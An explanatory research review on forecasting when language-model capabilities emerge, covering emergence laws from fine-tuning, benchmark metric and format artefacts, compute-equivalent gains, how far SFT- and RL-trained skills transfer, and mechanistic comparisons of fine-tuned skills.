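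Small changes in the data could also change the forecasts greatly. The researchers fine-tuned on two random samples at each dataset size. On CommonsenseQA, a forecast from the second sample alone was off by 0.035 nats, but one from the first alone was off by 1.557, too much to be useful. Withholding only the best checkpoint raised the error on the same benchmark from 0.003 to 0.985. The method's 90% range for that error was 0.858 to 1.800, so the forecast was badly wrong and its uncertainty was understated. Even the 3.9× reach on GSM8K is based on the earliest successful forecast and leaves out one from slightly better checkpoints that narrowly failed.

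Snell and colleagues then tried APPS, a set of harder programming problems, without knowing the outcome in advance. LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems at the first attempt, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning moved the emergence point within range of these models, as it had on the easier benchmarks. Using the fitted law, the researchers predicted that emergence under prompting would occur about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they converted to a size of about 325 billion parameters (roughly 250 to 500 billion). A different statistical method gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

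This forecast is hard to check because it concerns a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's corpus, which Meta keeps private and reportedly did not optimise for code. A later model that solves APPS problems after being trained on far more code would neither confirm nor refute it. The experiment does show that fine-tuning still shifts the emergence point on a more complex task and in a 70-billion-parameter model.

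### What the law leaves open

All the models in each fit came from one recipe and differed only in size and amount of training. Snell and colleagues warn that the law might not carry over to a different architecture or to *distillation*, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. In one of their experiments, changing the corpus alone moved the emergence point. A second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on a different mix of text that included a large collection of code, reached its emergence point on MMLU at a loss of 2.318, earlier than the first version's 2.226, with both losses measured on the same neutral text. From the 3B checkpoints of each version, the researchers correctly predicted which would come first, and they suggest that developers could use such forecasts to compare corpora with little compute. But a forecaster who had studied only the first version and assumed that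 the second would behave the same way would have predicted emergence 0.09 nats too late. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that frontier developers add afterwards.

The researchers also do not know why fine-tuning shifts the emergence point. On MMLU, neither putting more examples in the prompt nor training a short string of artificial tokens to place before the question moved it. Changing the model's parameters did, and a very restricted change (rank-1 LoRA) worked about as well as full fine-tuning. The researchers leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or surfaces a latent skill, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms the model already has.

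Snell and colleagues suspect that task-specific fine-tuning may do less for AI agents, which have to combine many skills to finish one job. The cyberattack with four mediocre components illustrates why. If fine-tuning fails to lift today's models above chance, the forecaster has no shifted emergence points to fit and cannot tell whether a skill is one model generation away or five.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two forecasting methods that don't use fine-tuning. One group measured performance finely enough to see progress in models of up to 2.4 billion parameters before their ordinary scores moved. Another group used simpler tasks on which small models already succeed, choosing those whose results correlate with later results on the hard task. Both methods require a measure or task that already shows differences among weak models, whereas fine-tuning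 can create those differences.

Chance also seems to affect when a skill emerges. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models with different random starting parameters abruptly acquire the same capability at different points in training, and that larger models tend to acquire it sooner and more often. In these experiments, the capability emerged when the model learned a particular *attention pattern*, a rule for which earlier words to use at each step. When the researchers copied the learned pattern into an earlier checkpoint, the capability could appear there too. Snell and colleagues found good agreement between the three sizes of OpenLLaMA, but that is only three training runs. If chance matters as much in large models, even a method that perfectly predicted when the average model acquires a skill would be wrong about when a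 particular model does.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast when individual training runs would produce induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The forecasts relied on the earlier formation of an internal component that passes on information about the preceding token. In 30 small models with the same configuration, the order in which this component formed almost perfectly matched the order in which induction emerged (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed about 15% of a training run before induction emerged. Across 80 runs with various settings, induction emerged at about 1.19 times the step at which the component formed. The study is a single-author preprint on small models. The method also requires a known internal precursor, which researchers would first have to find for a skill like hacking.

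### Whether emergence is an artefact of the metric

Some researchers doubt that there are any sudden jumps to predict. A widely used 2022 definition of such jumps by Wei and colleagues, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), requires that larger models have an ability smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their central claim, as summarized in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), is that a jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another.

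Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If general training raises the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Per-token accuracy improves in equal steps, but the benchmark score stays near zero and then jumps. A forecaster who tracked per-token accuracy would have predicted the jump without fine-tuning a model.

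Snell and colleagues reply that people often care about metrics that allow no partial credit, such as whether a program breaks into a server. They also still saw a sudden improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found the same on MMLU with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth.

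Those results show that a jump can remain under a continuous metric, but not that models suddenly gained the skill the benchmark is meant to test. MMLU usually presents four lettered options and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, performance improved smoothly with scale, even when measured by accuracy. At least part of the jump on MMLU therefore came from models learning to handle lettered options rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge. Snell and colleagues used the lettered format, so their successful forecast for MMLU may have been a forecast of skill at handling lettered options. The metric critics were right that a jump can depend on how performance is scored, but it can also depend on the format of the test.

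### Training on the test task

An emergence law assumes that the target model gets no special preparation for the task, but many general models get some. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, other than training on the test questions themselves. For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer data to the pretraining corpus, or choose the data mix that scores best on benchmarks in small trial runs.

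They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Their regression has the same flat-then-rising shape as the performance formula of Snell and colleagues, with compute in place of loss:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the emergence point on the logarithmic scale, α is the slope after it, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. On their own, these figures suggest that developers had learned to get much more skill out of the same amount of pretraining.

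The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of newer models fell to half a percentage point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained most, and some went from chance to well above it. To check this explanation, the researchers also created the advantage deliberately by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning both groups then erased the lead.

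The newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared without the lettered answer options. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers added lettered options. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

Trained-in and natural capabilities are harder to compare when the supposedly natural one may be partly trained in. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a 2026 model on a task, and an ordinary model from 2028 reaches the same score. If the later model's developer had put similar tasks into its training data, the scores would match because both models were trained on similar tasks, and the match would not show that general training produced the skill.

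Training on task examples also affects when a skill emerges. Among the older models, the emergence point on MMLU was about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining with no task examples and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 examples, about 23 times less. A forecast for models without such training will therefore predict too late a date if developers add task data in the meantime, which they have commercial reasons to do for any skill that customers want. This error should be smaller for a skill that developers try to keep out of their models, but it may not disappear, since data for a legitimate task such as fixing bugs can also help with an illegitimate one.

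Six hundred thousand mathematics problems can teach a model a good deal, so equal scores afterwards show only that task data can supply the kind of lead the newer models had. The older models did not necessarily have all the newer models' skills beforehand. The improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute shrank about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K, but did not disappear. The models are now old, though the finding also held on five harder benchmarks and for 36 further models with chat or instruction training.

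In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) extended the test to models trained specifically for reasoning. They first showed that the choice of fine-tuning data can distort such comparisons. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Emergence laws probably have the same weakness, because a forecaster who picks a poor dataset will see a smaller shift.

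Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the test questions, rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. The model never sees the correct answers to the test questions. The gains were nearly the same on questions held back from this training, so the model had not simply adapted to the questions it was trained on.

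In published results, reasoning-trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model beat the original by 27 points on average. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same practice, though some of the initial gap may reflect differences in testing, since the earlier scores came from various papers. However, models that had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model (DeepSeek-R1) kept a consistent lead, which suggests that some training adds ability that practice on the task cannot supply. On a benchmark of clinical decisions, for which no suitable training set existed, the method raised models' accuracy from low to comparable with doctors'. A low score on an unfamiliar test in a specialist field is therefore poor evidence that a general model lacks the skill.

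### Stating a fine-tuning gain in units of compute

Snell and colleagues measure the effect of fine-tuning in nats, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure it in percentage points or as a shift in compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an improvement such as fine-tuning, and a model without the improvement would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, if fine-tuning gives a model the score of an ordinary model with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

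Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate how much extra compute would match the gain from each improvement. Often they could give only a lower limit, as when an improved small model beat an ordinary large one. In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one study, 200 times more compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the program that checks solutions raised it by 8. The better training was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8. Most of the improvements they reviewed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

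Someone forecasting from a fine-tuned model can use this unit to measure how far ahead the model is on the trained task. The 23-fold shift on MMLU is similar to a compute-equivalent gain, but it measures how much less compute is needed to reach a given score. A compute-equivalent gain is usually defined as how much more compute an ordinary model would need to catch up. The two agree only if the gain is the same at every scale, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

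The conversion can greatly overstate an improvement when more compute hardly raises the score. In the checker example, suppose the 200-fold increase had raised the score by only 2 points. The same 8-point improvement would then be converted to a gain of 200 to the power of 4, or 1.6 billion. Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model that had further training on scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at 5 on GSM8K. They call some of their estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line assumption was wrong. Only the lower limit of 67 on MATH rests on a direct comparison, in which Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary PaLM with 540 billion.

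Early warning requires predictions in the range where extra compute hardly improves scores. Below the emergence point, ten times the compute may still give a score of zero, so a straight line through those scores can't show how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the fine-tuned one. An emergence law is more useful here because it estimates where scores start to rise. Above the emergence point, the compute-equivalent gain works better, though other biases remain. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well, and some of the large models used for comparison had too little training for their size, which made the gains look bigger.

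A compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show by itself when ordinary models will catch up with the fine-tuned one. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year and changed nothing else, a gain of 16 would mean a wait of two years. Better algorithms and data would shorten the wait, and task data in the general training corpus could shorten it further, so a date estimated from compute alone will tend to be too late.

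Finally, the figure applies to one task, whereas extra pretraining usually improves performance on many. Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute. It did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation tool. A forecaster who used Toolformer to predict the abilities of a model with 20 times the compute would have been roughly right about arithmetic but would have missed most of what such a model can do.

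## How far a trained-in skill transfers

Toolformer improved at the tasks its tools helped with and at little else. If trained-in capabilities are usually that narrow, a specialist model's test score shows little about what a general model with the same score could do. Early studies attributed this narrowness to the training method, first to imitation of a stronger model and then to supervised fine-tuning in general, and treated reinforcement learning as the exception. Later experiments suggest that the variety of the training data and the strength of the starting model matter more than the method.

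### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

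In benchmark tests, however, the imitation models were no better than the models they were trained from at academic questions, programming or factual questions, and were sometimes worse. Imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a factual benchmark, from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Starting with a larger model improved results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

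Style had misled the crowd workers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second attempt by ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original model to 98% for the imitation model. One imitation answer, about two learning algorithms, copied ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time missed such errors. Ratings by GPT-4, which also served as a judge, showed the same trends.

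Narrow imitation worked much better. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20% to 27% after training only on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. This closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. A forecaster who tested only factual questions would have badly overestimated how close the small model was to ChatGPT in general.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered weak models that copied mostly ordinary chat answers. Developers have since trained small models on long written-out reasoning from much stronger ones, and this transfers better. Wang and Heckel found, for example, that such models kept a lead after every model had practised the task. The warning about raters still applies, especially to skills that few people can judge, such as planning a laboratory procedure.

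### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Gudibande and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, whereas RL trains it on its own attempts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how far skills trained with each method transfer, using two tasks whose rules they could change.

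The first task was a card game in which the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. The second task was to follow directions through real city streets. The model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and an image version. In other tests, only the images changed. The model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, or trained on New York routes and was tested on cities around the world.

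Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. For the rule changes, they also received equal computing power.

| Changed task | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, new values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, new direction words (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, new direction words (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
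| Cards, new suit colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

SFT made the models worse on every changed task, and with new direction words it removed nearly all of their ability. RL improved all six scores, though only by 3 or 4 points when the card values changed. Without some SFT first, the model gave rambling answers and RL did not improve it. RL also could not restore the performance of a copy that had already had too much SFT. In the card game, RL helped more when the model had more chances to revise an answer after feedback, raising the score under the new rule by 0.5 points with one check per hand and by 6 points with ten.

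Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. As before, success on the changed task fell to nearly zero. They also built a "fake" version that gave the new instructions but still scored answers by the old commands, and the models did almost as well on it as in training. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the instruction about which commands to use, which had never varied during training.

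This shortcut resembles the one Geirhos and colleagues found with stars and moons. Lin and colleagues removed it with more varied data, replacing the four commands in each training example with random words and explaining those words in the prompt. The models then did much better with unfamiliar commands, and their scores in the fake version collapsed. So the failure came largely from the fixed prompt rather than from SFT itself.

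Models trained only on the correct moves for a 6×6 grid with one box did much worse on harder puzzles with a 10×10 grid or two boxes. Training on written-out reasoning helped considerably, and combining it with varied prompts matched or beat RL. But the reasoning examples came from a model already trained with RL on the same task. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a skill that transfers, but not whether SFT could have produced that skill without RL.

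Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the usual comparison between RL and SFT also gives SFT less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, but it learned from eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT typically gets one correct solution. When SFT got the same number of solutions, about 138,000, it transferred about as well as RL, even though about 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. The researchers attribute this to variety, because the larger datasets included more rare solution methods. The best mixture of solutions transferred better than RL, but 90% of it came from the RL-trained model, so this result has the same limitation as Lin and colleagues'.

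Some of the apparent transfer in that study may be skill at answering in the right format. On MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten options, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained one 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from a stronger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% probably means the marking program could not find an answer, and it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

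*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also accepts that RL usually transfers further than SFT, but proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

### How the starting model affects transfer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, it had also improved on programming (37.5% to 55.1%) and graduate-level science questions (44.1% to 63.3%). Several scores fell before they rose, so a test early in training would have missed this broader improvement.

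Repeated passes over the training data improved results, which is surprising if repetition encourages shortcuts. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 problems beat one pass over 20,000 on most tests, including 61.7% against 48.0% on competition mathematics. Eight passes over all 20,000 did better still, though with larger batches. Variety helped, but the model also needed repetition to learn from such long examples. Performance dropped broadly only when training was very aggressive, with twice as many passes and a high, constant learning rate.

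Ren and colleagues then tried much narrower data, 20,000 worked examples of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The examples contain only simple arithmetic, but they show a lot of trying, checking and backtracking.

| Model and test | Before | After Countdown training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, competition mathematics | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, programming | 37.5% | 43.8% |
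| Qwen3-14B, graduate science | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, competition mathematics | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, programming | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, graduate science | 20.9% | 25.3% |

Countdown can't have taught Qwen3 any science, so the model must already have had the knowledge and learned to use it more carefully. InternLM, which is larger but reasoned less well to begin with, improved on most tests but barely in mathematics. The gains also varied within the Qwen3 family when the researchers trained four sizes of model on the mathematics data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter one gained little or got worse, and mostly learned to write at length.

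When narrow training produces broad gains, it has probably brought out skills the model already had, and the forecaster's main risk is an underestimate. When narrow training produces narrow gains in a small model, the forecaster knows much less, because training on the same data might produce broad gains in a stronger model. Assuming that the skill itself is narrow would then lead to an underestimate.

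These results come from reasoning benchmarks, most of which have short answers that a program can check. The results may differ for skills that need a lot of specialist knowledge, because checking its work doesn't help a model that doesn't know the facts. Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same problems with RL, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They warn against reading this as a general advantage for SFT, since total compute was not equal and RL is sensitive to reward design.

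### Whether reinforcement learning adds skill

The dispute over whether RL installs skill or only surfaces it turns largely on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they usually run a larger number, *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt is a failure.

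Suppose a base model gets 10 of 100 attempts right on 80% of problems and never solves the other 20%. After RL, it always solves 60% and never solves the other 40%. For one attempt, the formula gives the base model a score of 1 − 90/100, or 10%, on each problem it can solve, and 8% over the whole test.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 54% | 60% |
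| 12 | 59% | 60% |
| 13 | 62% | 60% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% |

RL has made the model far more useful to someone who gets one attempt, and less useful to someone who can make 13 or more attempts and recognise a correct answer. But the averages don't show whether the model learned to solve anything new. The 60% of problems it solves might all be among the 80% that the base model solves, or they might include some of the 20% that the base model never solved. We would have to compare the two models problem by problem to find out.

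Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossovers like this in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on similar, unseen problems. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of 30 competition questions, the base model could solve 23, and an RL-trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model could not solve.

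To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the problems it rarely got right. One set of school mathematics problems had 25 of these, and the model's reasoning was sound in at least one solution to 24 of them. Programming problems are a further check, since a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

The same experiment shows that later gains from RL can be narrow. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the unseen ones. A forecaster who tracked only the training score would have overestimated how much the general skill was improving.

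The evidence that RL shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it barely extends that range. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and on one benchmark every trained model scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Training for longer with one of the algorithms lowered the score to 95.4%. These differences are small and near the top of the scale, whereas the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) had more than doubled on that benchmark.

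Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model limits what RL can find because there are so many possible texts to search. A program that learns the board game Go by RL can start from random play and discover new strategies. A language model has vastly more possible texts to choose from than Go has moves, and texts very different from what the model learned in pretraining are nearly always wrong. Imitation doesn't have this limit, and a model trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

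*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also argues that RL constrains language models. It cites *ProRL* by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), which argues the opposite, that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues don't rule this out. They studied fairly short training in which the model answers once and gets a reward, and they suggest that RL might go further with longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment.

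By 2026 the two sides had moved closer but still disagreed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* mostly supports the view that training surfaces skills the model already has, but it allows for a modest gain from sustained training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supports the opposing view, that training can add new skills. The puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* are still the clearest case of added skill.

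It is reasonable to conclude that RL can add skill, but that the short, single-stage training in many published experiments mostly made existing skill more reliable. The distinction between adding skill and making it more reliable is also less sharp than participants in the debate imply. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only about a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL then made the model reliable on that problem, it would look as if RL had created the skill from nothing.

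A base model's pass@k is useful for forecasting even if the dispute is never settled. If today's general model can break into a test server once in 200 attempts, RL could probably make it succeed much more often, and a later general model might reach the same rate without training aimed at hacking. How dangerous the rare success is today depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker practising on a private copy of the software can fail 200 times, but one facing a well-monitored live network may get only one attempt.

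### When training in one format destroys performance in another

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built an extreme case of failed transfer in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), presented at ICLR 2026 as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", before the same easy science questions. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

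The model then underwent RL on only the questions labelled A, with rewards only for correct answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

To explain this, the researchers treat the model as a weighted mixture of the two characters:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

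Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob would give answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. On questions labelled A, Alice often earns a reward and Bob never does, so RL pushes w₁ towards 1 without needing to change either character. The model then always answers as Alice, who refuses every question labelled B. It still has the knowledge to answer them, because the questions are the same under both labels and its accuracy on A is close to the original Gemma's 65%.

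The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and for two different sets of questions in place of the labels. But the researchers warn that their setup is deliberately simple and "may not closely resemble 'natural' generalization failures". They trained in the two characters themselves, in equal amounts, and tied refusal to a label more neatly than ordinary training data would. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

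Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models are a milder, unintended case, since they too could do the task but failed when its presentation changed. So a specialist model's score of zero in a new format is weak evidence that its skill is narrow. The forecaster should first try to bring the skill out, for instance by adding a few examples in the new format to the prompt.

### Breadth tests before a forecast

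Suppose a laboratory has trained a model to find security holes in C programs and wants to use its score to predict what general models will do. It should first test the model on the same programs with different instructions and a different answer format. It should mark each answer by both the new instructions and the old ones, as Lin and colleagues did. If the model fails only by the new instructions, it has learned a fixed format, and the laboratory can retrain it with varied prompts and test again.

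The test programs should then get harder, with more files or with security holes that arise only when two functions interact. After that, the test should move to related tasks, such as finding holes in Python web applications or repairing a hole after finding it. Someone must confirm that each reported hole is real, ideally by running an attack that uses it, because a confident, well-organised report would have impressed Gudibande and colleagues' raters even if it was wrong.

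The laboratory should give the untrained base model all the same tests, with one attempt and with several hundred, and compare which holes each model finds. If the base model finds, at least occasionally, nearly every hole that the specialist finds, training has mostly improved reliability, and general models may need only modest progress to catch up. If the specialist finds holes that the base model never does, it is more likely that training added a new skill. The laboratory should also test several stages of training and more than one size of model, since Ren and colleagues found that transfer can appear late in training and grow with the strength of the starting model.

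These experiments show how much a trained-in skill weakens when the task changes, but natural skills weaken too. Most of the experiments lack the best comparison, which is a general model. The laboratory could take an existing general model that finds about as many holes in the original programs as the specialist does, and give it the same changed tests. If both models' scores fall by similar amounts, the specialist is a fair guide to how broadly a natural skill transfers. If only the specialist's score falls sharply, the laboratory should limit its forecast to programs like those the specialist was trained on.

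## Whether the same skill uses the same internal computation

Two models can find the same number of security holes in C programs by different methods. Changing the test can expose the difference, but only if the tester thinks of the right change. Researchers can also compare the models' internal computations. Such experiments suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model mostly builds on parts the model already has, sometimes in new combinations, whereas training a network from scratch on one task can produce an entirely different method.

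### How researchers compare mechanisms

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer updates. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *MLP blocks*, which are small neural networks, transform the information at a single token. A *circuit* is a set of these components that together produce a particular behaviour.

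| Method | What researchers do | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read a fact from the activations | The activations contain the fact | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablation | Switch off a component and measure the damage | The model needs the component | Whether other tasks need it too |
| Pruning | Delete weights or neurons, keeping those that help a chosen task | The remaining parts are enough for the task | How they do it |
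| Activation patching | Copy a component's activations from one run of the model into another | The component carries information that changes the answer | How the model worked that information out |
| Steering | Add a fixed list of numbers to the activations | That change can cause a behaviour | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour that way |

Suppose a model reads "The apple is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q. Box F contains the" and answers "apple". A researcher runs it again with the ending changed to "Box Q contains the", then copies one attention head's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to "cup", that head carries information the model uses to choose which object to name. A probe might detect the same information in many other heads that don't affect the answer.

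A circuit found for one task may not be specific to that task, which weakens the evidence from finding the same circuit in two models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. One method built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks. With these circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, which was higher than the 0.23 overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task. Two models may therefore share a circuit for hacking only because both use those components for nearly everything.

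Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but they varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of all examples. Researchers therefore have to choose between a coarse description that fits most tasks and a fine one that fits little more than a single example. Experiments that predict exactly which mistakes an intervention will cause are more convincing than a list of shared components.

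### A wrapper over an existing skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to answer questions about strings of letters, such as how often *a* occurs. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

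Whether the models used this shortcut depended on their pretraining. If only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining had been about *b*, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with the same pattern as the fine-tuning strings. If pretraining had included many more questions about *b*, the model learned to count *b* properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. This supports the suspicion that models rely on shortcuts more often when they lack a general skill.

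Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, meaning a small change on top of an existing skill. In the models that used the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged performance on the new task. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. These results were clearest when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was a hundredth of its pretraining average. At a tenth of that average, fine-tuning could also change the underlying computation.

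The researchers found a similar effect in models that write simple children's stories. Fine-tuning these models to stop using plot twists mostly hid the skill instead of removing it. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained all the models on stories with twists. After 300 updates, twists appeared in 69% or 81% of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, and in 44% of the control model's.

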